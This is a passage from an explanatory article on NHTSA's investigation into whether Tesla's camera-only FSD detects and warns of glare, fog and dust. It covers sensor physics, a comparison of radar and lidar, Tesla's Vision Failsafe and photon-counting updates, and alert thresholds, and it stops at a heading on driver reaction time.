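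The six crashes could help ODI judge whether Tesla's update to the detection system worked. The original four all happened before Tesla began work on the update in late June 2024. If the six happened around the time Tesla reported them, they came more than a year after that work began, so some of the cars may have had the updated software. If one of those cars crashed in fog or glare without a timely alert, that would be direct evidence that the update had not solved the problem. ODI seems to be looking for this kind of evidence. In July 2026 it asked Tesla whether the car in each crash that fits ODI's definition had two newer features at the time: the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", part of Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility, and "Direct Photon Count Capability", a change to camera processing that Tesla says deals with glare.

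## How glare, fog and dust hide a vehicle from the cameras

A camera can show a vehicle only if the vehicle differs in brightness or colour from the background. Glare, fog and dust all reduce that difference. Once the difference is smaller than the random noise in the picture, no software can reliably find the vehicle in that frame.

### Glare

Each pixel on a camera sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, up to a limit. Beyond that limit the sensor clips the signal, as *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) describes in its camera model. A clipped pixel records only that the light was at least that bright. If a white van and the sky beside it are both bright enough to exceed the limit, their pixels get the same value and the edge between them disappears.

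A low sun also degrades parts of the image that do not clip, because some of its light bounces around inside the lens and spreads a bright veil over the picture. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this "veiling glare" to imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. Tesla's forward cameras look through the windshield, where dirt, grease, scratches and dents also scatter light and make glare worse.

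Stray light reduces the contrast between a car and the road. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the road has a brightness of 100 units and the shaded back of a car has 50, so the car is half as bright as the road. If stray light adds 400 units to both, they become 500 and 450, and the car is only 10% darker than the road.

The camera can shorten its exposure, which may stop the sky from clipping in the next frame. But a shorter exposure dims everything in the same proportion. The 500 and 450 become, say, 50 and 45, so the car is still only a tenth darker, and with less light the difference is harder to distinguish from noise. Shortening the exposure also can't recover detail in frames that have already clipped, because the sensor never recorded it. Exposure adjustment may therefore deal with light shining into the sensor, as ODI remarks, but only partly.

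A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record at once. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives 120 decibels for leading automotive sensors, or about a million to one, and notes that sunlight reflected off cars or the road can still saturate them. Some cameras widen the range by combining three pictures taken at different shutter speeds. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), this blurs anything that moves between the pictures, as nearly everything on a road does. In the simulations in *ISETHDR* (2024), sensors that split each pixel into parts reduced problems with both dynamic range and flare. But stray light mixes with the image before it reaches the sensor, so any later processing, including Tesla's direct photon counting, starts with an image that already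 contains it.

Researchers have measured glare's effect on vehicle detection much less than fog's. *PaniCar* (2025) calls the impact of lens flare on object detectors "underexplored". In *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026) added artificial flare to real road pictures and gave a detector an estimate of how badly flare affected each object. With the share of correct detections held at 70 percent, the detector found 1.2 percentage points more of the cars with the estimate than without it. They also tried software that removes flare before detection, but it took about a fifth of a second per image and sometimes erased traffic lights.

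*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports a much larger effect of glare on an indoor robot with a depth camera. The robot completed all 100 runs without glare but only 28 of 98 under severe glare. When its software estimated which readings were reliable, it completed 96 of 105. A slow robot in a corridor is only loosely comparable to a car on a freeway, but the improvement suggests that estimating the quality of the image can matter as much as the image itself.

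Track tests may miss the problem. *Reference Platform for ADAS Camera System Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on testing driver-assistance cameras, uses weather rules from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and rules out driving towards or away from direct sunlight. This makes tests repeatable but excludes the conditions of the Arizona crash.

In December 2025, Landymore reported in *Tesla Owner Says FSD Is Great …* that the investor Ross Gerber had posted a photo of a Tesla alert reading "Front camera blocked or blinded". Gerber said it appeared within two minutes of driving in the sun on a new version of FSD. Tesla fans blamed his dirty windshield. The sun and the dirt could both have contributed, since dirt on the glass can turn sunlight into glare.

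### Fog and dust

Fog droplets scatter some of a vehicle's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate this with a standard formula, Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the vehicle would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the vehicle's light that gets through. Subtracting A from both sides leaves I − A = (J − A)·t, so the difference between the vehicle and the fog behind it shrinks by the factor t. Dividing by A turns that difference into a contrast:

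C(d) = C0·e^(−βd)

- **C(d)** is the vehicle's contrast at distance d, meaning the difference in brightness between vehicle and background, divided by the brightness of the background.
- **C0** is its contrast in clear air.
- **d** is the distance from the camera to the vehicle, in metres.
- **β** is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light.
- **e** is the constant 2.718.

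Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which contrast drops to 5 percent of its clear-air value. That distance is ln(20)/β, or about 3/β, so fog with β = 0.02 per metre has a visibility of about 150 m.

A car with a contrast of 0.5 in clear air has a contrast of 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.07, at 100 m in this fog. If a detector needs a contrast of 0.10, it first picks up the car at ln(0.5/0.10)/0.02, or about 80 m. The 0.10 threshold is illustrative. Tesla has published no such threshold for FSD, and a neural network probably has no single cut-off, because detection also depends on the vehicle's size and shape.

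Better software adds less detection range as fog gets thicker. A detector that needed only half the contrast, 0.05, would find the same car at 115 m instead of 80 m. In fog three times as dense, with a visibility of 50 m, it would find the car at about 38 m instead of 27 m, a gain of only about 12 m.

Real fog is patchy, and dust is even patchier, but the law still holds if you add up the losses along the line of sight. A dust cloud 20 m thick with β = 0.15 hides a vehicle as well as 150 m of the fog in the example, so a truck on a dry road can raise enough dust to hide itself from the car behind. Direct sun reduces visibility further by lighting up the droplets or dust between the camera and the vehicle.

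Panwar and colleagues measured how fog affects a detector trained on clear images, using 7,188 simulated pictures at each of three fog densities. The simulated car is a Tesla Model 3, but its cameras are generic. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more vehicles and makes fewer false detections. A perfect score is 1.

| Visibility | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on fog |
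|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.69 | Not applicable |
| About 165 m | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| About 100 m | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| About 50 m | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The detector trained on clear images mostly failed by missing vehicles. In the densest fog it found 25 percent of them, down from 62 percent in clear air, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81 to 69 percent. Using software to remove the fog from the images before detection recovered at best a third to a half of the lost score. Panwar and colleagues explain that such software can restore the look of details that remain in the image but can't recover those the fog erased.

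The gains from training on fog are good news for camera-only driving because they mean that a camera's failure in fog is partly a matter of training. However, the fog was simulated, and the test counted vehicles only out to 100 m, so the results are weak evidence about detection at the longer distances that matter most at freeway speed. FSD's score would depend on how much fog Tesla trained it on, which is not public.

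### Losing a vehicle and never detecting it

ODI's finding that FSD "lost track of or never detected" a lead vehicle covers two different failures.

Driving software has to find vehicles and follow them from one frame to the next. A typical tracker matches each new detection to a vehicle it is already following and predicts where that vehicle will be next. If a frame contains no match, the tracker relies on its prediction, but after too many misses in a row it drops the vehicle. With ten frames a second and a limit of five misses, for example, half a second of dust would be enough to make the tracker drop a vehicle. Tesla has not published how FSD does this, and its neural networks may not keep an explicit list of vehicles.

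In steady fog, a car should not lose track of a vehicle it is approaching, because the contrast rises as the gap closes and makes the vehicle easier to detect. In the example, contrast rises from 0.10 at 80 m to 0.18 at 50 m. If FSD lost a vehicle it was approaching, conditions probably changed, such as the road turning toward the sun, the fog thickening, or dust blowing across. FSD may have failed to detect a vehicle at all, even without such a change, because the view was poor from the start or the vehicle came within range too late to be detected before the crash.

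Losing track of a vehicle can also affect the car's speed differently from never detecting it. A system that is following another vehicle limits its speed to keep a gap, so if the tracker drops that vehicle, the lane appears empty and the system may speed up. A system that never detected the vehicle keeps going at its set speed.

Tesla's records should allow ODI to tell whether FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. A vehicle that FSD lost should appear in the data and then disappear, while one it never detected would appear only in the video. NHTSA has asked for the video and data logs, along with graphics of the path FSD planned and the road users around the car.

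### What radar and lidar detect in the same conditions

Radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out laser pulses, and both time the echo to measure distance. Fog weakens lidar's signal much more than radar's. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across, so the waves pass through almost undisturbed. Lidar uses infrared light with a wavelength much closer to the size of the droplets, and the light has to cross the fog twice. If β is 0.02 for the laser as well, less than 2 percent of the light survives the round trip to a car 100 m away.

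*RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a public collection of recordings from real roads in different weather. The scores below are average precision, out of 100, for finding cars in three dimensions. A range covers several detectors.

| Sensors | Normal weather | Fog | Sleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 74–82 | 44–49 | 45–50 |
| Camera and lidar | 77–81 | 46–47 | 45 |
| Camera and radar | 52–56 | 55–63 | 14–52 |
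| Radar | 50 | 53 | 42 |

Lidar is far better than radar in normal weather and slightly worse in fog. The radar scores probably don't mean that fog improves radar, because the foggy drives had different roads and traffic. The table has no camera-only row, so it doesn't show how a system like Tesla's would have done. But *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 K-Radar sequences by the quality of their camera images and found nine in which snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no objects were visible.

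*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated test of vehicles that share their sensor data. In fog, a system with lidar and cameras scored 33 out of 100 and the best version with radar and cameras scored 65, though the two scores may not come from exactly the same scenes.

Two other studies show that lidar struggles to detect objects even at short distances in very thick fog. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) placed cars 10 to 20 m from a lidar in a parking lot and filled the gap with artificial fog. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest echoes from each laser beam. In the worst fog, the car's echo was among the three strongest for only 35 percent of the beams that should have hit a car. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used two recordings from a real vehicle in heavy fog and estimated that its lidar could detect objects no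 more than 17 to 19 m away. That fog was about ten times as dense as the fog in the worked example.

Radar's advantage is smaller outdoors than theory suggests. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, tested all three kinds of sensor on fixed targets up to 250 m away for two years at an English weather site. Fog and rain degraded all of them. On one foggy morning, the radar signal kept weakening while visibility stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to water building up on the targets and the sensor. On another morning, as the fog was lifting after sunrise, the camera started to overexpose the white parts of its target. They conclude that no simple weather measurement predicts how well a sensor will work, so a vehicle has to judge its own sensors' performance.

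The evidence on dust comes mostly from mines and building sites. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a 2026 review of sensing in surface mines, describes a long trial of a 77 GHz radar and a lidar on working haul trucks. Dust did not greatly reduce the radar's range or the number of measurements it made. In other experiments in the review, dust began to disturb the lidar's distance measurements once it blocked just over a quarter of the light. In *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a vehicle raised dust so dense that it produced the lidar's strongest echoes, but cones and a mannequin behind it still reflected strongly enough for a filter to separate them from the dust.

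Radar also has problems with dust, including false echoes and a coarse picture of where things are. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) adds that damp dust can stick to the surface in front of a radar and stay there.

Sunlight does not wash out radar, so radar's clearest advantage over a camera is in glare. The only fatal crash of the nine happened in glare.

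### The dispute over radar

Tesla began dropping radar from new cars in May 2021. Nedelea (2024), in *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving*, writes that newer software also disabled the sensor in older cars, so FSD in those cars uses only the cameras. Depending on when Tesla built it, the 2021 Model Y in the Arizona crash may therefore have had a radar that FSD did not use.

Electrek says Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of the change, warning that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's public explanation that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. Musk has also argued that radar and lidar reduce safety because they can contradict the cameras and confuse the software.

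Combining radar with cameras is a real engineering problem because the two can disagree. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty lane. If the software follows the radar, the car may brake hard for a bridge or a road sign, and the driver behind may hit it. If it always follows the camera, the radar is useless. Older car radars made this choice harder because they could not easily tell a stopped car from a sign above the road, so their software often ignored stationary objects. The 4Runner in Arizona was stationary, so Tesla's old radar might not have prevented that crash.

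The K-Radar results show that combining sensors can make performance worse. In sleet, one camera-and-radar system scored 14, far below the 42 scored by a radar-only system. The camera is the more likely cause, which is the reverse of what Musk describes. Another camera-and-radar system scored 52 in the same weather, so the outcome depends heavily on how engineers combine the two. Similarly, the indoor robot did much better in glare once its software gave less weight to unreliable readings.

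Some designs that combine radar with cameras would not have helped in crashes like these. *CLOCs-R* (2026) describes a system that attaches radar echoes to objects the camera has already found. The radar improves the speed measurements, but the system finds hardly any more objects. If glare hides a vehicle from the camera, the system has no object to attach the echo to. In FogDrive, adding radar to cameras and lidar raised the detection score at every fog density, but only by about 0.01. The simulated radar covered less than half of the vehicles, which may have limited the gain.

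In private messages that Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published in 2025, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. He argued that the car would be safer with cameras alone than with the radar available. Lambert replied that high-definition radars were already on the market, and says that Musk did not respond to that point. Musk's argument is reasonable for the radar Tesla removed, but much weaker for the newer imaging radars used in the K-Radar and mining results, because they give a more detailed picture.

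Musk also argues that people drive by sight, so a car with cameras and enough intelligence should be able to as well. Nedelea answers that cameras don't perceive depth the way human eyes do. A more basic problem is that people drive badly when they can't see. Ikeda and colleagues cite about 40,000 US crashes a year to which fog contributes, and police said that glare had also contributed to the collision that the 4Runner stopped for. A car that sees no better than a person in fog or glare needs to slow down as a careful person would.

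None of this establishes that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Nobody has published a test of FSD with and without radar in these conditions.

### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla may have internal evidence on the question. During the first stage of the investigation, it gave ODI a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The public learned of the document from NHTSA's July 2026 letter, but its contents are still secret. The title appears in the letter in square brackets, which NHTSA's rules require for confidential information, so Tesla may have wanted to keep even the title private.

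ODI writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to design changes to the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. ODI asks for all internal communications about the document, the technical reports and test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design change affecting the alleged defect. ODI does not say who wrote it, when, or what it concludes. Electrek infers the document's argument from its title, which is weak evidence.

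Other questions in the letter may produce more useful evidence. ODI asks what part each sensor played in every version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 to 2026, a period that begins before Tesla removed radar. It requests any reduced-visibility tests from before or after the change, and any comparisons between versions. It also asks for the maximum distances at which each system can detect an object and identify one in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. With those figures, ODI could replace the illustrative 80 m in the worked example with a measured distance for FSD.

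## How FSD is meant to notice that its cameras are impaired

When glare, fog or dust hides a vehicle, FSD can still warn the driver if its degradation detection system picks up the poor image quality. As far as is publicly known, that system relies on the same cameras, so it has to assess from the images themselves whether they are clear enough for driving.

### Measuring the picture

The simplest checks calculate statistics from the pixels. Software can count clipped pixels, measure contrast by how widely brightness varies across the image, and measure sharpness by how abruptly brightness changes between neighboring pixels. Glare raises the number of clipped pixels, while fog lowers contrast and sharpness. These checks are fast and need no training, and an engineer can see exactly why one raised an alarm.

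They also go wrong easily. An empty road through snow or pale desert has little contrast even on a clear day, so a contrast check may raise a false alarm there. A patch of glare could also hide a car while barely changing the average for the whole image, so a check based on that average could miss it. For a generic camera with a 50-degree view and an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, a car 100 m ahead covers about 26 by 21 pixels, less than 0.05% of the image.

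The software therefore has to check small regions of the image, especially the road ahead. The flare-aware detector built by Ma and colleagues works at this scale. But a small region contains less information, and a shadow or the back of a dark truck can look like an image fault.

### Training a network to recognise a bad picture

Engineers can instead train a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. They show it many images labelled as clear, foggy, dusty or full of glare, and it learns to score each new image, say from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm. With enough examples, a classifier can learn to tell a snowfield from fog.

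A classifier's accuracy depends on how its training images are labeled. A person can label an image as foggy, but the label needs to reflect whether the driving software would miss a vehicle in it, and people and networks don't fail on the same images. Engineers can get more useful labels from the driving software's own mistakes. If a recording plainly shows a stopped car at 30 m, the car was almost certainly there two seconds earlier at 80 m, and engineers can check whether the software detected it then. If it didn't, they can label the earlier image as too poor for the software.

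Training a classifier to detect impaired cameras takes recordings of the conditions that impair them, and even a company with millions of cars may have few from dust storms. A classifier trained mostly on fog and low sun may therefore underestimate how much dust impairs a camera.

The glare tests on an indoor robot, described earlier, are the best recent evidence that such estimates help, although that robot had a depth camera as well as an ordinary one.

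### Why software can be confident about a road it cannot see

Object detectors usually attach a confidence score to each object they report. If the scores fall across the whole scene, the image may be impaired. NHTSA seems to think Tesla may use a method like this. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks how FSD identifies an obscured view and gives "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as examples. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert to the driver.

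A detector gives no score to a vehicle it misses. In dense simulated fog, the clear-weather detector that Panwar and colleagues tested missed most of the vehicles, but most of its detections were correct. A monitor that looked only at those detections would greatly underestimate how much the fog had impaired the detector.

Impairment is hardest to notice when the road appears empty. A typical detector labels each part of the image "vehicle" or "no vehicle" and has no output for "can't tell". Most parts of most training images contain no vehicle, so when the picture carries no information, the network tends to default to "no vehicle" and give that answer a high score.

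That answer is usually right, so a check on confidence alone will not catch the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead 1 percent of the time. The detector finds a share r of such vehicles and never reports one that isn't there. When it reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is:

P = 0.01·(1 − r) / [0.01·(1 − r) + 0.99]

If the detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear air, P is about 0.05 percent. If it finds 25 percent in fog, P is about 0.75 percent. The risk of a hidden vehicle is 15 times as high in the fog, but the software's confidence that the lane is empty should still be above 99 percent. An alarm set to go off when confidence drops below 95 percent would not go off in either case.

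The detection system needs to estimate r, the probability that the software would detect a vehicle if one were there. It can do this indirectly by checking whether the software still detects things that ought to be visible. If the software could follow the lane markings out to 100 m a moment ago and now loses them at 30 m, visibility has probably dropped. A tracked vehicle that disappears without leaving the lane is another sign of reduced visibility. Engineers can also run several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, although networks trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer.

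A second kind of sensor gives a more independent check. If radar returns an echo from a lane that looks empty on camera, one of the two is wrong, which is a reason to drive cautiously even before the software can determine which. Such contradictions help reveal a degraded camera, though Musk regards them as a drawback of radar. Tesla gave up this check when it moved to cameras alone.

### What is public about Vision Failsafe

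Tesla introduced its first degradation detection system when it moved to Tesla Vision in 2021. In the July letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", but does not describe how either works. The word "legacy" suggests that the first is the 2021 system or a later version of it, and that the Ranker is newer. NHTSA asks whether each car that crashed had the Ranker installed, which fits this reading. The Ranker may well be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but NHTSA does not say so.

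NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla detects impaired cameras with a trained classifier that has labelled categories. For both versions, NHTSA asks for the size of the datasets Tesla used for training and testing, the number of examples showing fog, glare or airborne dust, and the "classification threshold / cutoff point". It also asks for ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. These would be odd questions to ask about a simple contrast check, and NHTSA had already read Tesla's confidential answers from the first stage when it wrote them. Still, this is an inference from the questions, and the design may be a mixture.

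The name "Ranker" may also be a clue to how the system works. In machine learning, a ranker puts items in order instead of sorting them into categories. People often find it easier to say which of two foggy pictures is worse than to say whether one picture is too bad to drive by. Engineers can train a network on such comparisons to score each picture by how bad it is, and Tesla could then set the alarm at any point on that scale. However, Tesla may use the word to mean something else.

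NHTSA also asks Tesla to sort reduced visibility conditions into those FSD recognises and keeps driving through, those it recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. If Tesla answers fully, NHTSA can compare the nine crashes with the company's own list of conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

Little of this is likely to become public soon, because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its earlier answers secret. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists eight newer questions that Tesla got six more weeks to answer. The questions about the two failsafes and the algorithms behind them are not on that list, so Tesla's answers to those were due on August 12.

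### More warnings, more false alarms

Any detector that gives a score needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as the detector. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe FSD. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours), and its cameras are impaired for 20 of those minutes. Its engineers can choose between two settings of the same detector.

| Setting | Impaired minutes caught | Impaired minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
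|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 | 2 | About 100 | 15% |
| Strict | 12 | 8 | About 10 | 55% |

The sensitive setting catches 90 percent of the impaired minutes, but about five out of six of its alarms are false. Clear minutes outnumber impaired ones 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging only 1 percent of them is enough to produce most of the alarms. A driver would get a false alarm about every 100 minutes and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. With the strict setting, false alarms come about 17 hours apart, but the detector misses 8 of the 20 impaired minutes.

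Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.8 percent of the time, the same as the strict setting and more often than the sensitive one, which is right 99.0 percent of the time. That is a good reason for NHTSA to ask Tesla for separate counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses, and clear pictures that correctly triggered no alarm.

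Switching from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches 6 more impaired minutes but adds 90 false alarms, or 15 for each extra catch. The sensitive setting is better if missing an impaired minute does more harm than 15 false alarms. The choice seems easy if a false alarm only puts a message on a screen, but it is harder if each one also makes the car brake on a clear freeway with someone close behind.

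NHTSA asks Tesla about every change it has made since April 1, 2023 to reduce false detections of reduced visibility and the "false positive braking or slowdown events" that went with them. This wording suggests that FSD may slow the car as well as alert the driver when it detects reduced visibility. NHTSA also asks what technique Tesla used, with "threshold tuning" as its first example, and whether the system then missed more real cases.

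The period covered by the question starts almost eight months before the Arizona crash. If Tesla raised a threshold in 2023 because owners complained about needless braking, the detector would have been less likely to respond to glare by the time of that crash. NHTSA has not said that Tesla did this. Tesla could also have reduced false alarms by training on more or better-labelled images, which can be done without losing real detections. The before-and-after counts should show which it was. According to the NHTSA memo, Tesla's answer to this question was due on September 23 because the company needed more time to gather studies showing whether the changes had worked.

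Engineers can also reduce false alarms by making the software wait for several bad frames in a row. This filters out brief flickers, such as the sun flashing between trees, but delays real alarms. Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), a page of Tesla release notes, gives an input rate of 36 frames a second for FSD version 13.2.1 on newer cars. At that rate, waiting for 36 bad frames would delay an alarm by a full second.

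### The update begun in June 2024

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death. The update and the crash are likely connected, because NHTSA lists "updates made in response to known subject crashes" among its findings in the document that closed the first stage. NHTSA does not say which crashes prompted which updates.

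When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it said it would look into the "scope of compatible vehicles", so it seems to have considered that some cars could not run the update. Older Teslas have much weaker computers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Tesla installed its Hardware 3 equipment from early 2019 through early 2023. Musk said on Tesla's April 2026 earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*) that Hardware 3 has one eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, so it moves data in and out of memory far more slowly. The 2021 Model Y in the Arizona crash dates from the Hardware 3 years. If the update needs the newer computer, it will not reach cars like that one.

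Two later releases contain changes that sound related. Tessie reports that FSD 13.2.1, from December 2024, brought "improved camera cleaning", which NHTSA has asked Tesla about. Cleaning may reduce glare but does nothing about fog or dust in the air. Not Tesla App's *2024.45.25.15 (FSD 12.6.1) Official Tesla Release Notes* lists a feature called "Camera Visibility Detection". The feature may detect camera degradation, but its name alone doesn't establish that it is the update Tesla began in June.

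Even Tesla may find it hard to tell whether an update like this has worked. According to NHTSA, the company's internal documents often measure performance in "regressions", and NHTSA wants to know how Tesla defines the word. In software, a regression is usually something a new version does worse than the old one. For example, a detector retrained on fog could become worse at glare. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, described the same difficulty in testing robotaxis on the company's April 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said the test cars could go many days without an intervention, so "you can't easily know whether you're improving or regressing". The problem should be worse for dust storms, which are rarer than ordinary interventions.

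### Direct photon counting

On the same call, Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked how Tesla would handle sun glare, fog and dust with cameras alone. According to Rev, Musk answered that glare "does not blind the camera", because Tesla uses "direct photon count". He said that an image signal processor normally turns the sensor's readings into a picture, which washes the image out and adds noise, and that Tesla bypasses this step. A car can then "drive pretty much straight at the sun", Musk said, and see in fog slightly better than the average person.

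Part of this is sound engineering. An image signal processor is designed largely to make pictures that look good to people, and it discards information to do so. Suppose a sensor records brightness in 4,096 steps and the processor reduces them to 256 by dividing by 16. A car at 3,890 and the road behind it at 3,900 both end up at 243, so the car can't be told apart from the road. Real processors use more complicated curves, but they can lose faint differences in the same way. A network that works from the original readings still receives the ten-step difference between the car and the road.

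But those readings don't help when clipping or stray light has already hidden the vehicle. Musk's claim is plausible when processing has washed out the picture, but not for glare in general. He gave no measurements and did not mention dust, though Langan had asked about it.

NHTSA understood Tesla to claim a breakthrough that "eliminates" the degradation caused by glare. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla to provide the tests behind that claim, identify the cars that have the feature, and assess for each crash whether the feature would have improved detection.

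The idea was also older than the April 2025 call suggests, although Musk said the breakthrough came "some time ago". Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays* describes an object detection network that already used photon counts and had been upgraded for low visibility. The version number dates that release to late 2022, almost a year before the Arizona crash. If the Model Y in that crash had up-to-date software, it was probably already using photon counts to detect objects when it drove into sun glare.

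That would weaken the claim that photon counting eliminates the problem without disproving it, because Tesla may have used photon counts for only part of the software in 2022 and extended them later. NHTSA treats "Direct Photon Count Capability" as an update that a car may or may not have had when it crashed.

Photon counting could also affect the warnings, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla changed the failsafe's triggers or thresholds because of it. If the cameras handle glare better, Tesla can reasonably let FSD drive through more of it without an alarm. But if Tesla overestimated the improvement and relaxed the threshold, drivers would get fewer warnings in conditions where FSD still misses vehicles. The failsafe also has to assess the same data that the driving software uses. If it checked processed images while the driving software used the original readings, it could raise alarms about glare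 that the driving software had handled well.

### Did Tesla change the cameras on older cars?

In April 2026, a month after the upgrade, Tesla said on another earnings call that it had changed its cameras, but accounts differ on which cars got the new ones. Transport Topics reports that Tesla had changed cameras "on older vehicles", meaning cars already on the road, to address the issues under investigation. According to MarketBeat, Musk said that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the NHTSA filings refer to older vehicles, which suggests that Tesla changed the cameras in new cars and that the investigation concerns cars built before the change.

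MarketBeat's version seems more likely. On the same call, according to Alvarez, Musk said that Hardware 3 cars would need new computers and new cameras to drive without supervision. He called doing this at service centres "extremely slow and inefficient" and proposed small factories in large cities instead. He probably wouldn't have described replacing cameras as a future problem on that scale if Tesla had just done it across its older fleet. Tesla may still have replaced cameras in a smaller group of cars.

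If only new cars got the cameras, the change doesn't help most of the 3.2 million vehicles in the investigation. Neither account describes how the new cameras differed. A better lens coating would reduce stray light, and a sensor with more dynamic range would clip less, but neither would help much in fog.

### Version 15 and bad weather

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026. Tesla says the new version should choose more appropriate speeds in bad weather, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. This change may be more relevant to these crashes than a better camera.

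A car that slows down when visibility drops depends less on warning the driver in time. In the fog example from the previous section, the detector first picked up a car at about 80 m. If the software reacts in half a second and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a moderate rate for a damp road, it can stop within 80 m from about 52 mph. In the denser fog, where detection starts at 27 m, the maximum speed falls to about 29 mph. To choose such a speed, the software has to estimate how far the cameras can see, which is the same problem that the degradation detection system has to solve, so it would not slow the car down if it mistook glare for a clear, empty road.

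Tesla has published no test of the new behaviour in fog, glare or dust. It claims a 25-fold improvement in safety, based on critical interventions. That claim is about driving in general, and Nedelea points out that Tesla gives no starting figure.

The new version at first went only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, according to *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026). Musk had said in April that version 15 would run on the newer computer, so Hardware 3 cars may never get it in this form. NHTSA may already know more, because it asked Tesla to describe any relevant change planned for the next 120 days. Tesla's answer was due on September 23, about two months before the release.

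Version 15 also shows a realistic view of the car's surroundings on the screen, called Reality View. The Chinese outlet 极果 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？*, reports that an owner saw a clear road on the screen in fog too thick to see through. The outlet says the software estimates visibility in each small square of the image, distinguishes fog from haze and glare, and then generates a new picture without the fog. If this is correct, FSD now checks the image region by region, but the article gives no source for the explanation. A clear picture also doesn't prove that the cameras could see the road, because generative software fills gaps with what is likely to be there, which in fog is usually an empty lane.

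### Three crashes out of nine

The only public estimate of what these fixes would have achieved comes from Tesla's analysis of the crashes. According to NHTSA, the analysis indicated that the update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, because "affected" could mean an earlier alert, a slower impact or no crash, and "may" leaves open whether the update would have made any difference.

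Tesla probably could not have said much more. Running new software on recorded video can reveal whether it raises an alarm earlier than the old software did, but not how the driver would have responded. As far as NHTSA's description shows, the analysis also leaves out direct photon counting, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of all Tesla's changes.

The figure of three may also be generous. If Tesla developed the update partly in response to these crashes, its engineers may have used the same recordings to improve the detector and then to test it. Software usually does better on cases its developers have worked with than on new ones. Crashes or near-misses that the engineers had not seen would be a fairer test.

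Tesla's estimate is consistent with NHTSA's concern that the updated system also fails, but doesn't confirm it. Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of the other six crashes, or may have improved the detector again since the analysis.

Electrek reported in March that NHTSA "found" that the detection system fails to warn drivers. That fits what NHTSA wrote about the crashes it had reviewed, but the agency was more cautious about the system as a whole. In July, NHTSA was still asking Tesla how the detection system worked.

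## When the alert comes and how much time a driver needs

Detecting a poor camera image helps only if the system alerts the driver in time to act. At 65 mph towards a stopped vehicle, the driver needs the alert between three and eight seconds before impact, depending mostly on how quickly they respond and how well the tyres grip.

### What the driver sees and hears

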